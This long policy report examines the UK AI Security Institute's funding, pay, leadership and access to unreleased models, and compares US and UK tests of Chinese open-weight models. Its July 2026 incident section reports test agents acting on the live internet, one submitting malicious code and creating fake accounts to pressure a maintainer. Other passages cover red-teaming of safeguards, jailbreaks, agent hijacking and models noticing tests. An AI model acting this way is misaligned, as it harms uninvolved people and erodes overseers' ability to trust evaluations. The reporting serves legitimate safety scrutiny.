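Job security in government usually compensates for lower pay. The America First Policy Institute complains that career officials are so hard to dismiss that agencies hesitate to hire. But in 2025 new recruits, who were still on probation, were the easiest staff to remove, and still no statute protects the centre from being abolished or having its purpose changed again. Transformer suggests that the House bill could help the centre attract talent by making it more stable.

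Burns's removal may have discouraged other people with industry experience from applying, especially those who had worked at Anthropic. The removal is the clearest case of political interference in the centre's staffing, but nobody has shown that a researcher refused a job or resigned because of it. AP reported in November that the centre had "experienced departures" without saying how many, who left or why. NIST could fill part of this gap by publishing how many people join and leave the centre each year.

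## The UK AI Security Institute: pay, recruitment and access to unreleased models

The UK institute has several times the money and staff of the US centre, and it can hire researchers from almost any country. But its access to unreleased models is no more secure than the US centre's. British law gives the institute no power to demand the models, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt the institute's access.

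### The £66 million budget and the extra £120 million

The AI Security Institute has £66 million in funding per financial year and says it has long-term resourcing commitments. It separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

American comparisons put this budget at either six or eight times that of the US centre. The likeliest reason for the difference is the loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which some people count as part of the US centre's budget and others leave out. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, so the two ratios are

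$86m ÷ $15m = 5.7 with the loan

$86m ÷ $10m = 8.6 without it

With a slightly lower exchange rate, or rounding down, the second figure would be eight. The loan has ended, so the higher ratio is the better guide to fiscal 2027, at least until Congress passes a new budget.

Neither ratio measures testing capacity directly, because the institute also pays for research elsewhere. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement the institute published in June 2026, lists more than £27 million in awards to over 60 teams through its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended. It also lists about 200 staff. A £66 million budget works out to £330,000 per person, or roughly $430,000, which is close to the $454,000 that the Institute for Progress's prices imply for the US centre. (If the grants come out of the £66 million, the true figure is lower.) Britain therefore has about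 six times as many staff as the US centre for about six times as much money, so its testing body is not much cheaper to run per person.

The budget is due to grow. On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an "additional £120 million" for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period this covers. It is probably a total for several years, because another item in the same package, £10 million for studying AI's effect on jobs, is marked "per year". Spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the annual budget by 61%, to £106 million; over five years, it would raise it by 36%, to £90 million. The word "additional" suggests new money, but some of it might go towards extending the present budget into later years, which would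 make the yearly rise smaller. For now £66 million is the only official annual figure.

### Base pay and the technical allowance

The institute offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary base salary and a technical allowance. Its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers working on the control of AI agents, explains that the jobs fall outside the pay framework for the government's digital, data and technology specialists because they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety. The right-hand column below shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary.

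| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

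Take someone who joins at the bottom of level 5. The base salary of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380 make £105,000, all of which arrives as normal pay. The institute then contributes to the pension on the base alone:

£61,620 × 28.97% = £17,851

That brings the package to about £122,850. A pension contribution on the whole £105,000 would be £30,419, so calculating it on the base alone saves the government more than £12,500 a year. A colleague at the top of level 5 earns £10,000 more but gets the same pension contribution. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 doesn't increase the contribution either, because both levels have the same base.

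This arrangement lets the government raise pay for a small group without changing its ordinary grades or taking on much larger pension costs. It suits researchers who want the cash now and plan to stay for two or three years, but is worse for those planning a career in government. The June advertisement for the director's post offered £100,000 to £162,500, with a pension contribution of £28,970 on a salary of £100,000. A director on the minimum would earn £45,000 less than a level 7 researcher but receive a larger pension contribution.

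At $1.30 to the pound, the top technical salary is about $189,000, slightly below the top of the American federal scale. The allowance has raised British pay roughly to the level that American officials complain is too low to compete with industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government for less than private-sector pay. In its job notices, the institute promises recruits early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, and opportunities to publish. A developer that withholds a model therefore also weakens the institute's offer to recruits.

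### Visas, clearance and secondments

According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. This is a large advantage over the US centre, whose employees must be American citizens. Policy and operations staff have to meet the normal civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others.

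A technical applicant submits a CV and a short statement, then takes one or two skills tests, such as a coding task, and has two to four interviews. The institute has dropped the rigid answer format that many civil service interviews require. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and the government's baseline security check, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check.

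Security vetting limits what the open nationality policy can achieve. The counter-terrorist check and security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and developed vetting, for the most sensitive work, usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from California can start in a job that needs no vetting but may have to wait two years for one that does. Jobs that need vetting are likely to include work with the intelligence agencies, where government testers can add the most to what a company's own staff can do.

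Some people join the institute on secondment or as consultants, with different benefits from employees. Secondment lets the institute borrow a specialist whose salary it could not match. This is more awkward if the specialist's employer develops frontier models, because the specialist has a job to return to at a company whose models the institute tests.

By November 2026 the careers page listed no open technical roles, though the institute was still collecting expressions of interest, including from researchers with ideas for controlling AI agents more than a year ahead. The £120 million had been public for only a few weeks, so the lack of openings may simply mean that hiring plans did not yet reflect the new money.

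### Changes of leadership in 2026

In June 2026 the institute's leaders came from intelligence and industry. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had also come from AI companies.

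All three posts changed within about six months. In June the institute advertised for a permanent director to lead it jointly with a chief research officer. The director handles policy, national security and operations, while the chief research officer runs the science. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and its careers page listed Irving as the "former" chief scientist.

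Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her departure from the two posts ended a useful arrangement in which the person in charge of the institute's technology could tell the prime minister directly what the testers had found. The government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course".

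These changes were more orderly than those at the US centre, where one director lasted days and the next about three months. The government gave a reason when it announced Leung's move, and kept her involved. But the changes came close together, in the same months as the arrival of a new prime minister, the abolition of the parent department and a dispute with Washington.

Turnover among ordinary researchers is much harder to judge. The institute reports having "over 100" technical staff, but that total could stay the same even if a third of them left and were replaced. It expects a new director to stay for three years, though the contract does not require this. A yearly count of staff who leave, including how many join companies whose models the institute tests, would show how well the technical allowance works.

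### Agreements with developers and what the tests changed

The AI Security Institute works with developers through voluntary agreements, which vary in scope. On its home page, the institute announces a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that expands their collaboration. A research memorandum provides for joint work but need not guarantee early access to any particular model.

The institute's closest technical contact with developers is through its Red Team. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a separate recruitment notice, describes the team's three groups. The misuse group attacks safeguards and shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The alignment group looks for models that deceive their users, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of a company's systems. Frontier companies let the control group attack the measures meant to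 contain a model that misbehaves. All three groups need information that customers never see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say the institute's pre-deployment tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI reported in September 2025, for example, that from May the British team had attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The team sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some through engineering fixes and others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. Anthropic similarly redesigned its safeguards after the British and American teams found a universal jailbreak.

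The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to a letter by two ministers that the law firm Wiggin quotes. Anthropic had already decided to limit the model to selected users, so there is no sign that the finding changed the company's plans, but it changed what the government told the public. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, also said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

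In their system cards, developers also credit the institute with finding flaws, but none of these cases shows a company delaying or abandoning a model as a result.

Early access also gave Britain little protection from US government decisions. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had taken effect on 12 June, as written also covered British government testers.

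### The July 2026 testing incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. The institute declared a security incident, contained it within about an hour of discovery and published an account on 4 August with a full technical report. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* traces the activity to one hacking challenge, which the institute had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet.

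In the best-known case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

The agents could do this because the institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Each choice helps testers to see what a model can do, but with both in place, little except the models' own restraint kept the agents from reaching strangers. The institute discovered the problem by monitoring its network traffic, which is a sound second safeguard. The one-hour figure is counted from that discovery, when the unauthorised activity had already begun.

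The numbers show why such behaviour is easy to miss in advance. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If every run had carried the same risk, a pilot of ten runs would have shown nothing wrong 43% of the time:

(1 − 10/122)^10 = 0.43

The actual risk differed between models, so this is only a rough guide. But a small trial that goes well is weak evidence that running the same test a hundred times on the open internet is safe.

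The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the model often recognised that such an attack would do harm. A warning in the instructions is therefore a poor precaution. Testers need barriers that work however the model behaves, such as a mock network or a short list of permitted websites. These barriers make a test less realistic, which matters more as models get better at recognising artificial settings. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

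Anthropic published its own study the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The company pointed out that the test had run with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off, but it also called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Both disclosures reflect fairly well on the people who made them. The institute published an embarrassing failure of its own within a week, while the US centre was under orders not to publish reviews of American models. But the institute investigated itself. Nobody would let a company be the only judge of its laboratory's safety, and a public body that tests dangerous models with the safeguards off should face outside inspection too.

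### The interruption of access in September 2026

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute around the start of September. Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked for models to be held back until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

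The first refusal became public weeks before the White House request did, so either officials had made the request earlier or Anthropic had a reason of its own.

The White House wanted time to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, so a government may want to secure its own networks first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". By that reasoning, the US could claim first access to every new model, however secure its networks were.

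Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between *Politico*'s report and the *Telegraph*'s report of 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Seventeen days is more than half of the 30 days that developers may offer the US government under the June executive order. If an American review took up all the time before a launch, the British testers would get the model at the same time as the public.

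The reversal restored the developers' freedom to share models, but it gave the institute no right to them, and the administration could repeat its request before the next release. The Straits Times described the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

The British government also depends on AI developers for resources. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from the institute, but ministers expecting a gift of that size may be less eager to confront either company for withholding a model.

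### The letter of 29 November 2026

The AI Security Institute has unusually direct influence over the British government. It advertises direct lines to the prime minister's office in its recruitment notices. Its director leads its work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks.

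De Zoete and Burnikell used this access on Sunday 29 November, when they sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of those MPs, gives the wording. In the first passage, the directors reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI might come to build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, they concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they also called "highly uncertain".

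Later accounts dropped some of that caution. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after reading the first passage. The story also quotes a firmer judgement from the directors, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

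The letter's most concrete evidence comes from the institute's own tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The difference is large. In two years, a length that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every five months grows

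2^(24/5) ≈ 28 times

This is good evidence about hacking, which the institute can test directly. It is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, since a model may get better at hacking without becoming able to run a research programme. To measure recursive self-improvement, the government would need to know how companies use AI internally.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the subject, published the same day, explains that AI agents already write code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If the process speeds up, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can measure them or prepare safeguards. The primer also covers what evidence would help governments track these changes. Testing a finished model a few weeks before launch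 would supply little of that evidence, because the model's answers don't reveal how much other models contributed to its development.

Burnham announced with the letter that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to companies and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). His four principles were human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good.

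Burnham was probably already preparing a change of policy before the letter, which gave him technical authority for it. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and he told the committee that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as with the institute. A cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 are unlikely to have been prepared overnight. He also cited figures from the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The subject had become urgent the week before, when an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

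Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset". The institute has no statutory powers, so support from both main parties matters a good deal.

### Voluntary testing and the case for regulation

Critics of the British approach argue that an institute without powers cannot replace law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this promise was based on hypothetical future abilities when Labour made it, and that Mythos, which uncovered thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, has since made the need real.

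Byrne raised a similar doubt with Burnham at the hearing. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept principles such as transparency. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly and that even some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. His reply doesn't address what happens when a company declines.

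One defence of the institute is that its founders never meant it to regulate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described it as a research body whose findings would inform policy. If Britain lacks a regulator for frontier models, ministers and Parliament are responsible. The institute could test models for a regulator as it now does for the prime minister. Keeping testing separate from regulation would also protect the frank exchanges on which the best tests depend.

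A harder problem for the critics is that the most important developers are American. A law requiring companies to submit new models to the institute before release in Britain would have helped in early September if Anthropic had held its model back for commercial reasons. It would also have given companies a reason to refuse the White House's later request. But the administration could have replaced the request with an export control, as it did in June, and a company forced to choose would almost certainly have obeyed its own government. The company could then have launched the model everywhere except Britain. The institute would have learned nothing more, and British businesses would have been unable to use the model for their own defence.

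So a legal right of access would work much better against reluctant companies than against a hostile American government. It still seems worth having, because reluctance is the more common risk and a refusal under such a law would at least be public and have consequences. Under the present system, outsiders learned that Anthropic had withheld a model only because a newspaper found out.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers that use Inspect as their common software, and to set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. They also suggest research on tracing the actions of AI agents and on verification, where the institute might be a trusted broker because it is outside both AI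 superpowers. They acknowledge that the first of these proposals would need a wider mandate, and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. Their plan would keep the institute useful during another interruption, but it would not replace the institute's most distinctive service, which is telling ministers what an unreleased model can do.

Burnham's November measures leave this question open. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules. In its statement, the government announced no comparable bill for the companies that build the models. It asked those companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Burnham told the committee that independent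 experts might work inside the AI companies, but he did not say who would send them there if a company refused.

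## US and UK tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

The US centre and the UK institute have tested open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (maker of GLM, formerly called Zhipu AI). The US centre published six assessments of these models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with the UK institute. The series continued after the halt to the centre's public reports in June 2026.

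| Models | Released | Assessment published | Time between | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 8 months for R1, 6 weeks for V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Best Chinese model so far, slightly ahead of V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Under a month | About 8 months behind |
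| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | About 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber, far behind US leaders |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

### DeepSeek R1 and the report of September 2025

The centre could have published its first results much earlier. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one person's account, but it fits the public record, which shows that the centre lost its first director and changed its name during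 those months.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

The centre measured capability as the share of tasks a model solved. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

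The centre compared how much it cost to reach a similar level of performance with each model, because a model with cheap tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) may need many more of them. On average, one of the American models cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.

The testers measured resistance to hijacking by giving AI agents ordinary office tasks and hiding malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. The testers also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

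The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) four times as often as the American ones. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Downloads measure use only roughly, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file every night.

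Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". These claims went well beyond the measurements. Solving fewer programming tasks does not make a model dangerous, and many users were evidently content with DeepSeek. Giving results as ratios also made the report sound more dramatic, since "12 times more likely" could describe 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%.

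The security findings deserve more trust than the cabinet secretary's summary of them. The weights are public, so anyone can test whether a common jailbreak works on R1-0528. The private benchmark results are harder to check, so readers have to trust the centre, and that is more difficult when the secretary uses its work to advertise American products.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The gain was modest in software engineering, where Kimi solved 56.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, against 54.8% for V3.1 and 63.0% for GPT-5. In cybersecurity, the two Chinese models tied at 40.0% on one test, but the gain was more than modest on CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 50.5% against 36.7% for V3.1. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one mathematics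 test, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

The centre also put political questions to the model in four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the CCP's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A tester working only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The result contradicts a claim in Just Security that the centre has found alignment with these talking points deepening with every new Chinese model and across languages.

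Few people were using Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows six of the benchmarks, with CAISI's combined score in the last row.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
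|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
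| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks the company chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The centre found it about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimated lag by six months. The centre says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. The set included PortBench, which the centre keeps private, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, so developers are very unlikely to have trained on either.

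DeepSeek's V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench. This difference is weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests, because GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same two scores as V4 Pro. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from very strong ones, since most good models now do well on the older SWE-Bench Verified. The mathematics tests also separate the top models poorly, because a score of 97% leaves little room for another model to be ahead.

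### How test scores become a lag in months

The combined score comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The centre treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This allows comparisons between models that were not all given the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough. The five fields have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each field.

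The centre converts the capabilities to a scale like the one chess players use for ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, so its odds are higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

In the last step, the centre converts scores into a time lag. It plots every model's score against its release date and looks for the date when American models matched the Chinese model's score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well as V4 Pro, released in April 2026, so the lag is eight months.

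If the American frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, it gained about 58 points a month. The statistical margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or roughly half a month of progress. That is much smaller than the six-month difference between the estimates based on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and on the centre's.

A lag in months describes past progress and does not predict when the Chinese developer will catch up. The difference in ability can also change while the lag stays constant. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points more than Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older, so the frontier was then moving at least 1.5 times as fast as its average since August. A developer that stays eight months behind a frontier moving at that speed falls further behind in ability.

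### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

CAISI's fullest published account of its methods is its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The model was level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level on cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI finished the work on 8 July and published it nine days later, so testing took up most of the month between the model's release and the assessment's publication (CAISI, 2026).

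Part of the fall in the overall lag from eight months to six probably comes from a change in the tests. In the V4 Pro assessment, abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the combined score, and V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2. The centre left that benchmark out for GLM-5.2 and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber used for both models, their scores were within about two points of each other. Yet the centre matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it had matched with V4 Pro.

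The UK institute, AISI, describes a simpler method in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It runs open-weight and closed models on the same tasks, matches each open-weight model with a closed one that does about as well, and counts the months between their releases. AISI found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months for models it had tested internally in 2025.

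Part of the British evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier. Only eight tasks were at expert level, so the set is better for comparing models that are moderately good at hacking than ones that are excellent at it.

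The institute also had the models attack mock corporate networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag here must be more than seven months, which is outside the institute's headline range.

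The institute treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the knowledge to perform the next step of the attack, or it may fail to keep track of a long plan. The reason matters less to an attacker than whether the attack succeeds, and the Chinese models seem further behind on long attacks than on short puzzles.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's independent analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 scores as well on cyber as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This is consistent with the upper end of the British range.

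| Source | Model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| US centre | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 months |
| US centre | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK institute | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK institute | GLM-5.2 | Mock networks | Almost 7 months |
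| UK institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mock networks | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The American figure of eight months and the British figure of four to seven months do not conflict, because the first covers DeepSeek's model across many subjects and the second covers only cyber, with GLM-5.2 in the lead. Both bodies did measure GLM-5.2's skill at mostly short cyber tasks, and both found it level with Opus 4.6. They reached this result with different tasks and statistics, which makes it the most solid in the table.

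The centre's tests also bear on a dispute about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that distilled Chinese models only appear to match American ones "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, that this no longer consistently held, citing GLM 5.1's hacking skills. The centre's later tests support part of each view. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. But it did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, even though Z.ai had placed its coding ability between two later versions of Opus.

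### The safeguards of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, selected the one that worked best against each model, and then tested that attack on new cases. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than to break other open-weight models, but fewer than to break closed American models.

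The model also refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten requests to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, when the testers didn't say the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The ten exploit tasks are probably the better guide to how much the safeguards would hinder a criminal, because a criminal has no reason to announce a criminal purpose.

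The centre calls these results a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who runs the model on their own machines can retrain or edit it to stop refusing. Good safeguards in an open-weight model protect honest users from embarrassing answers and some hijackings, but offer much less protection against a skilled attacker.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The US and UK governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published their findings a week after its release, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities. The governments used few tests because of the way the model was hosted, but the paper does not explain the problem further. Without the weights, they must have relied on a copy running on someone else's servers, where a tester may be reluctant to send private test questions.

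They used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for each stage, from crashing the program to running its own code on the victim's computer.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference was starkest at the top stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. The strongest models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

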